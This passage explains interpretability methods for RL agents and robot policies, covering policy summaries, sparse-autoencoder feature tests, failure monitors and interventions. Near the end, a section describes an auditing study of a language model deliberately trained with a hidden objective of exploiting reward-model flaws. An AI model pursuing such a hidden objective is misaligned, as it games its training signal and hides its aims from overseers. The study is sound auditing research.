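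Admoni and colleagues then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study with 192 participants. In the first task, participants watched a two-minute recording of one agent, read the text, and watched the video summary. They rated the text higher on every question, and 75.5 percent thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behavior.

In the second task, each participant saw either text or video summaries and, for each summary, picked the matching agent from three short recordings. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). These results don't show that text was better than video, and they are too imprecise to show that the two were equally good, although Admoni and colleagues write that text matched or surpassed video. For the short-sighted agent, participants who read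 the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate.

Some participants liked the text because it seemed objective or explained why the agent made odd turns. But GPT-4 Turbo received only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, not information about how the network chose those actions. Any reason it gave was a guess from behavior, like a viewer's own, except that a viewer knows she is guessing.

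The study did not test whether the text helps people predict what an agent will do next. Admoni and colleagues mention predicting behavior in new scenarios only as future work.

### Five tests for a description

The tests below apply to both features and agents. Each can expose an error that the others might miss.

| Test | For a feature | For an agent | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second pool | Repeat the scoring on a different corpus | Record the agent in different levels or from different starting positions | A pattern that exists only in the original pool |
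| Random baselines | Score descriptions of other features, and features from an SAE trained on a random network | Score descriptions of other agents, including a random one | A score or pattern that would appear without the supposed cause |
| Held-out prediction | Predict which new texts activate the feature, sampling from all its firings | Predict the agent's next action in new states | A description that fits only the selected examples |
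| Near misses | Include inactive texts that closely resemble activating ones | Include states that look similar but lead to different actions | A description that is too broad |
| Intervention | Change the feature's activation and check the model's output | Change the supposed cause in the environment and check the agent's action | A correlation mistaken for a cause |

How good a description's score looks depends on the baseline. Paulo and colleagues got median fuzzing scores of 0.51 for random descriptions and 0.55 for features of an untrained SAE. Both are close to chance, so ordinary features look good against them. An SAE trained on a random network is a much harder baseline. In the largest model that Heap and colleagues tested, its scores overlapped with those for the trained network.

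Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations of several neurons whether a text fits a description. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored 0.73 with 16 neurons whose descriptions were similar and 0.69 with 16 random neurons. Without the comparison to random neurons, the score of 0.73 would look like strong support for the descriptions.

Accuracy at predicting an agent's next action also needs a baseline. If an agent moves forward in 70 percent of states, someone who always predicts "forward" is right 70 percent of the time, knowing nothing else about the agent. A fairer test measures accuracy separately for each action and takes the average. With three possible actions, always predicting "forward" then scores 33 percent.

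A near miss for the short-sighted agent would be a room with the key just outside its field of view. Someone told only that the agent finds keys efficiently would predict that it heads for the key, so a better summary would also include how little it sees. Ordinary recordings may contain few such situations, and someone testing the summary may have to construct them.

Interventions can show what a feature does even if nobody can describe when it fires. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, although it scored only 0.6 in detection. To score a description of a feature's effect, they compare text that the model generates with and without the intervention:

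S = average of log p(z | altered text) − average of log p(z | normal text)

Here p(z | text) is the probability that another language model assigns to the description z after reading the text. A positive S means the altered text makes the description more likely. The score depends on the strength of the intervention, because a strong enough one makes the model produce nearly the same words every time, which are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions that change the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount.

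Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some features that seem meaningless from their top examples may therefore just be easier to describe by their effects.

Changing an agent's surroundings is simpler. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin directly tests a description that attributes the agent's success to seeking the coin.

Setting a feature to zero and measuring how much worse the model performs is less informative. Delisle and Tan found that the features that jointly reconstruct extremely large activation values also make other contributions, which normally cancel out but no longer do when one feature is removed. In four models, removing only the part of a feature unrelated to the large values still caused 88 to 100 percent of the average damage. A large drop in performance therefore doesn't confirm a description. The description is better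 supported if the intervention changes the particular output it predicts and similar changes to other features do not.

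## What behavior shows and what internal representations show

A recording of a robot gripper closing short of a bowl does not show whether the policy located the bowl incorrectly or closed the gripper too early. Ahmed and colleagues developed a method called MIND to tell these cases apart by tracking SAE features inside the policy while the robot runs.

Their policies are *vision-language-action models*, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written instruction and return the robot's next movements. One, OpenVLA, is a single language model that writes actions as tokens. Another, π0.5, has a separate part, the *action expert*, that produces the movements. Most tests were run in LIBERO, a simulator with tabletop tasks such as putting a black bowl on a plate.

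If the feature for "gripper closing next" were active while the feature for "gripper near the bowl" was inactive, MIND would report an early decision to close. If both features were active while the gripper was still short of the bowl, a misjudged position would be the more likely explanation. Both conclusions depend on the features being named correctly.

### Names that have to pass a test

Instead of reading top-activating examples and looking for a pattern, Ahmed and colleagues fix a list of concepts in advance. *State concepts* describe the current situation, such as the bowl being in the gripper. *Decision concepts* describe the coming action, such as the gripper closing next. The simulator records which concepts are true at every moment, and each feature gets a name as follows:

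1. Choose a firing level of 0, 10, 20 or 30 percent of the feature's highest activation, and count the feature as firing whenever it exceeds that level.
2. For each concept and level, measure precision and recall on recorded frames that the SAE did not train on.
3. Discard the pair if its precision is below 0.9, its recall is below 0.05, or the feature fired fewer than 50 times.
4. Name the feature after the remaining concept with the highest recall.
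5. Repeat the measurement on new episodes, keeping the name and level fixed. The same minimums apply, and the firings must come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one of them.

Suppose the gripper is about to close in 2,000 frames, and a feature fires in 285 of those frames and 15 others. Its precision is 0.95, so it can be named "gripper about to close" even though its recall is about 0.14.

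On OpenVLA, 28 to 59 features per group of tasks had names that held for new starting positions. No neuron, random direction or single coordinate of the activation vector passed this test, nor did any feature of an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the policy. This result is better than Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random language models would suggest, perhaps because a random network's activations still differ between words, but the network has not learned when a gripper should close.

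The comparison with random directions matters as much as the thresholds. Some concepts, such as the hand being open, apply to every action token in a frame. For one task on a physical robot, 3,231 random directions in the action expert passed the rule for such concepts, compared with 61 SAE features. Ahmed and colleagues report these concepts separately.

The low minimum for recall causes a problem for diagnosis. A feature can be named "gripper near the bowl" and still be inactive in 95 percent of the frames where the gripper is near the bowl. When the feature fires, the gripper is very likely near the bowl, but its inactivity may be only weak evidence that the gripper is elsewhere. A diagnosis that the gripper closed too early depends on that inactivity. Feature absorption can cause a feature to miss frames in this way.

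Ahmed and colleagues' results show that a concept can be present without a named feature. On the physical robot, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses the whole activation vector, to detect each concept. The probes found every concept, but only some had a named SAE feature. Yet when a concept's features stay inactive, MIND reports that the policy did not represent it. A probe for the same concept would help check that claim.

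### Clamping a named feature

To find out whether the policy acts through a named feature, Ahmed and colleagues clamped features at 1.5 times their highest recorded activation while the simulated robot performed a task. They then measured how often the arm moved in the named direction. These are some of the results for OpenVLA, as shares of time steps:

| Named movement and task group | No clamp | Named feature clamped | Other features clamped | Random direction added |
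|---|---|---|---|---|
| +x, Spatial | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| +y, Goal | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Turn, Goal | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Down, Spatial | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Down, Object | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

Clamping raised the share from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00 for twelve of the fourteen motion concepts. The two exceptions, the downward movements in the table, both reached 1.00 when Ahmed and colleagues added the directions of all the features with the movement's name. The controls rule out the explanation that any large disturbance would push the arm the same way.

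All fourteen tests concern the arm's direction or rotation. None clamps a gripper command or a state concept on OpenVLA, so they don't directly support the diagnosis of early closure.

Clamping had the opposite effect on π0.5. One feature fired when the arm was about to move along +x, but clamping it reduced the share of such movements from 0.36 to 0.06. Clamping random features gave a share of 0.48. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal in directions they had fitted to labeled data, so they attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its decisions rather than to an error in the feature's name.

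A signal can predict one thing and cause another. High brake pressure in a car predicts high speed, because drivers brake hard mostly when they are going fast, but pressing the brake harder slows the car down. It is unknown whether π0.5 has any features that behave this way. A feature's name can still be used to monitor the policy, but anyone who wants to steer the policy with that feature must first test what changing it does.

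### Predicting a failure and explaining it

MIND's failure monitor records whether each named feature is active, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it recently switched on or off. It combines these numbers into a score and raises an alarm when the score stays high for three frames. In its linear version, the score's difference from that of an average successful frame splits exactly into contributions:

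s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here zⱼ is one of the recorded numbers, z̄ⱼ is its average over successful frames, and wⱼ is its weight. Adding up the terms for all features with the same name shows how much that concept contributed. A language model then turns the largest contributions into a short note.

In one failed attempt to move the bowl, the alarm came 32 steps after the attempt had gone wrong, and the features for a grasped bowl had never fired. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30 percent of the evidence, and another 32 percent came from normally always-active features being inactive.

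Ahmed and colleagues evaluate failure detection by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. On π0.5 in LIBERO, the named features scored 0.991 and a monitor using the raw activations scored 0.988, a difference within the margins of error. The features gave false alarms in 3 percent of successful attempts and the raw activations in 6 percent, but that is a difference of only about three attempts out of 88. The π0.5 score also comes from a monitor based on decision trees, so the exact split above does not hold for it.

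The named features have no clear advantage in accuracy, so the case for them rests on the explanations. These usually reflect the recorded features correctly. On OpenVLA, 85 to 89 percent of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and moving matched the record. But the notes gave the correct type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, while a mechanical rule applied to the same record got 16. On π0.5, the notes were correct in 33 percent of cases and the rule in 36 percent. Ahmed and colleagues think the concept list lacks the stages that distinguish one type of failure from another.

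A simulator records where the gripper was and whether it grasped the bowl, but it has no label for whether the policy misjudged the distance. That diagnosis is harder to check because only an intervention could test it.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, found similar results for prediction on OpenVLA, with an AUROC of 0.81 for SAE features and 0.80 for raw activations. They also asked whether warnings came early enough to help. They returned the simulator to saved moments and reran the policy to estimate when its chance of recovery fell to 10 percent or less. A lenient alarm caught 88 percent of failures before that point but went off in 64 percent of successful attempts. A strict one reduced false alarms to 14 percent but caught only 33 percent of failures in time.

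Rogers and colleagues also used features to choose which recordings to watch, ranking the recordings for each feature by its highest average activation over any 40 steps. Of the top 30 recordings for one feature, 29 ended in failure, and in those with the highest activation the robot reached a moka pot and then stayed almost still. This method is a kind of policy summary that uses a feature's activation as the score. It is useful for OpenVLA because the model learned by imitation and has no Q-values to rank states by.

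Such rankings need a baseline. The robot succeeds in only 12 percent of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, so a feature that merely detects this task would have mostly failures at the top of its list. This is less likely to explain the feature whose recordings show the stalled robot, because its failures came from four tasks.

### How many features apply beyond a few episodes

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, drew a less favorable conclusion from some of the same policies. They call a feature *general* if it responds to the same kind of event, such as a grasp, in many episodes, and *memorized* if it responds to one episode, one scene or a narrow version of a task.

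| Policy and training data | Features | Memorized |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, ten LIBERO tasks | 9,389 | 99.55% |
| π0.5, 40 LIBERO tasks | 7,175 | 97.37% |
| π0.5, recordings of real robots (DROID) | 6,649 | 89.19% |

More varied training data went with more general features, but even on DROID only about one feature in ten was general.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on how Swann and colleagues trained their SAEs and named the features. Swann and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a frame before training, and a person interpreted the features by looking at episodes in which the features fired. Ahmed and colleagues kept the tokens separate and tested every name on new episodes, which gave them many features that also worked on episodes not used for naming.

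There is some independent evidence that averaging loses information. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced a policy's activations with an SAE's reconstruction while the robot was working. π0.5 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts with a separate reconstruction for each token, but in only 3 percent with averaged tokens, even though the reconstruction accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in the averaged activations.

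Other policies tolerated averaging, and one performed better with it. Grant and colleagues also averaged only action tokens, whereas most of the tokens Swann and colleagues averaged were image tokens. Swann and colleagues tried keeping more tokens separate and found the resulting features generally harder to interpret.

The published counts conflict less than the conclusions. In MIND's test, names held for at most 59 of the 16,384 features (0.4 percent) in an OpenVLA SAE. Swann and colleagues classified 0.4 percent of OpenVLA features as general. On π0.5, MIND's monitor used 4,425 named features, about 12 percent of those in its six SAEs, but it did not require their names to hold on new episodes. MIND's counts would also exclude a general feature for something missing from its concept list.

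The new episodes in MIND's test also resemble the old ones. Swann and colleagues point out that all ten tasks in LIBERO's Spatial group share one scene, as do all ten in its Object group. A feature could therefore pass the test on an unseen task from either group while responding only to that group's scene.

The classifier that Swann and colleagues used has its own weakness. They fitted it to 30 features they had labeled by hand, leaving out ambiguous ones. For LIBERO, it computes

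P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36ℓ)

where σ converts the sum to a probability. Among episodes in which the feature fires, o is the average number of separate bursts, a is the average peak activation, and ℓ is the average length of a burst as a share of the episode. The remaining quantity, c, is the share of all episodes in which the feature fires.

A feature that fires once in every episode, with a peak of 0.5 and bursts that last a tenth of the episode, would have a 43 percent probability of being general, so it would probably count as memorized despite firing in every episode. If it fired twice per episode, the probability would be 83 percent. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that some features seem highly general but fire only at the beginning or end of an episode. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) uses the same four statistics, along with others, to compare VLAs with policies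 that predict future images, so the way these statistics treat single bursts could affect later work too.

Both groups agree that some features are general and affect what the robot does, but they disagree about how many. Settling this would require applying both definitions to the same SAE and testing the features in new scenes. When reading top-activating examples, it is useful to check whether the ten best clips come from ten scenes or from one.

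### Following an object or a stored position

Many VLAs succeed in more than 90 percent of LIBERO tasks but fail if someone moves an object by a few centimeters. As with the coin in CoinRun, a recording of a successful grasp doesn't show whether the robot was following the object or going to the place where the object had always been.

Grant and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by *activation injection*. They recorded a policy's activations during task A, then inserted them while the policy ran with the scene and instruction for task B. If the activations represented the idea of picking up an object, the robot should have picked up an object in the new scene. Instead, the movements of π0.5 were closer to those of task A than to those of task B 99.6 percent of the time. The rates for two other policies were 52 and 57 percent, where 50 percent would mean the movements were equally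 likely to be closer to either task.

In a test with a physical arm, Grant and colleagues moved the original object 10 to 15 centimeters before inserting the activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position, even when nothing was there. Inserting a random direction of the same size almost never made the arm perform the recorded task.

This shows that the inserted activations contain a position rather than a reference to an object, but not that the policy normally replays stored positions. The injection replaced activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, where the coming movement may already be almost fully determined. Without the injection, the same policy went to the moved object, so it must have used the current image to find it. A fairer test of memorization would also insert activations at earlier layers to find where the object's position enters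 the calculation.

### Adding internal evidence to a summary

An SAE study requires access to the network and a lot of preparation. A simpler option is to annotate each clip in an ordinary policy summary with information from inside the agent.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) added *saliency maps* to clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's choice. To compute it, they divide the network's output for an action among the inputs to each layer, working backward from the last layer until every pixel has a share.

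Huber and colleagues found only mixed benefits from the maps. Consistent with this, Towers and colleagues later found that people who saw an image of this kind identified an agent's goal no better than by guessing. A map can show that a ghost influenced Pac-Man's next move, but the viewer still has to work out whether the agent was fleeing from the ghost or trying to eat it.

*Integrating Policy Summaries With Reward Decomposition For Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* combines HIGHLIGHTS with an explanation of the rewards the agent expects. *Reward decomposition* splits each Q-value into parts, one for each source of reward:

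Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Consider a car that can overtake or stay in its lane:

| Action | Speed | Lane | Collision risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 8 | 1 | −3 | 6 |
| Stay | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

The car overtakes because the gain of 4 points for speed outweighs the loss of 3 points for the lane and the added risk. Another car might overtake to reach a better lane, and clips of the two cars could look identical. Two user studies found significant benefits from both the summaries and the decomposed rewards.

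The numbers are still the agent's own estimates, so a dangerous maneuver will look sensible if the car underestimates the risk of a collision. The agent also has to learn the parts separately, so this explanation isn't available for every existing policy.

### What recordings supply and what they leave out

Someone deciding whether to use a robot first needs to know what it does and how often it fails. OpenVLA succeeded in 51.6 percent of the 500 attempts that Rogers and colleagues recorded. It succeeded 80 percent of the time at putting a book in a caddy and 12 percent of the time on the task with the two moka pots. Nobody could have learned either of these two rates from an inventory of its features. Nor could they have learned how much harm a failure would do, which depends on whether the robot drops a plastic bowl or a pan of hot oil.

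People outside the company that trained the policy can also observe its behavior. A customer can run the robot in her own kitchen without seeing its weights. Methods that use internal features depend on records of behavior too. MIND takes its concept labels and examples of failure from simulator or robot runs, so mistakes in those labels would affect the names it gives features and its failure alarms.

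Sometimes a question about an agent can be answered from recordings of its behavior, without examining its features. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, an agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, and every correct placement under one rule is wrong under the other. The agent often tries a move that fits one rule and switches if the game rejects it. Its weights don't change during the test, so it must be using the earlier rejection to switch.

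An SAE trained on the agent's activations has features that match this strategy. One fires when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1 at the start of an episode, a move that succeeds about half the time. But the recording already shows which shape and bucket the agent chose. A feature that tracked which rule the agent currently favors would be more informative, especially if changing it made the agent choose the other rule. The study does not report such a test.

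Recordings are weaker evidence about causes, as with the gripper and the bowl. They can also leave it unclear whether the policy has information that it doesn't use. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. The video shows that the instruction didn't stop it, but not whether the network distinguished that instruction from one to do the task.

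A linear probe on the late layers of each language-capable policy could identify the type of instruction with more than 99 percent accuracy, so those layers contained this information. But a probe doesn't show whether the policy uses the information. In four of the five policies, Grant and colleagues could make the robot choose the right goal without any instruction by editing the activations where the instruction would normally be, so those policies could act on this kind of information.

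Two actions can also look alike but have different mechanisms. A robot might pick up a bowl and a can by the same general process or by separate memorized ones. Swann and colleagues found a feature that fires when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When they increased the feature's activation in three tasks with different objects, the robot hovered above the object each time without picking it up. This is some evidence that the three grasps share a mechanism, which recordings of similar-looking grasps could not have established.

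Increasing another feature, which normally fires while the robot carries an object, made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. But Swann and colleagues warn that many features with clear top-activating episodes had little or unpredictable effect when changed.

### Finding a language model's hidden objective

Searching for a model's hidden objective tests how much behavior alone can reveal about its causes. In the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They taught it about flaws in *reward models*, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model learned to give the kinds of answers it had been taught that reward models overrate, including kinds it had never been rewarded for.

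Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. This result is consistent with the idea that a model's replies show what it does but often not why.

The successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, so their success isn't evidence for internal features alone. Someone who searches that data and finds many documents about flaws in reward models has a strong clue without looking at any activations. The teams used SAEs, data searches and carefully chosen prompts. Because only one team was in the restricted condition, differences in skill or luck could also explain the result. Separating these influences would require several teams in each of four conditions: weights and data, weights only, data only,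 and neither.

### Using one kind of evidence to test the other

Behavior can identify what needs explaining, features can suggest a cause, and an intervention can test that cause by its effect on behavior. For the robot that closes its gripper too soon, the procedure would go like this:

1. Record many attempts from varied starting positions. Find out how often the gripper closes short of the bowl, and collect successful attempts from similar positions for comparison.
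2. Write down the rival explanations and what each one predicts, before looking at any features.
3. Check the relevant features in both the failed and the successful attempts. If a feature is silent, use a probe to find out whether the policy represents the concept in some other way.
4. Change the suspected cause while the robot runs, with changes of equal size to unrelated features as a control.
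5. Count failures again, and look for new kinds of failure as well as the original one.

The two explanations for the bowl lead to different predictions:

| Observation or test | Gripper closes too early | Policy misjudges the bowl's position |
|---|---|---|
| "Near the bowl" features as the gripper closes | Inactive | Active |
| Keep the gripper open for longer | The arm continues to the bowl and grasps it | The arm still stops short |
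| Give the policy a clearer view of the bowl | Little change | Fewer misses |

The first row shows only a correlation, and an SAE can miss the concept. The methods in the other two rows change what the policy does or sees, and neither requires a perfectly named feature. To connect the failure to a particular feature, a researcher could hold the "gripper closing next" feature at zero until the arm reaches the bowl. Given the reversal on π0.5, it would be wise to check first that lowering the feature delays the closing.

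A few striking videos are not enough to establish that an intervention reduces failures. Suppose the gripper closes short in 30 percent of attempts, and the intervention reduces this to 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs about 120 attempts with the intervention and 120 without it. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* notes that such tests are resource-intensive for robots because each one requires a full run, so it makes sense to use recordings and features to narrow the list of causes before testing any.

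If changing one feature has no effect, the proposed cause may still be correct. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature made no difference in 28 to 92 percent of the combinations of concept and task they tested, depending on the policy, which suggests that several features often carry the same information. The next test should change all the features with the same name together, as Ahmed and colleagues did for downward movements, which a single feature could not fully control.
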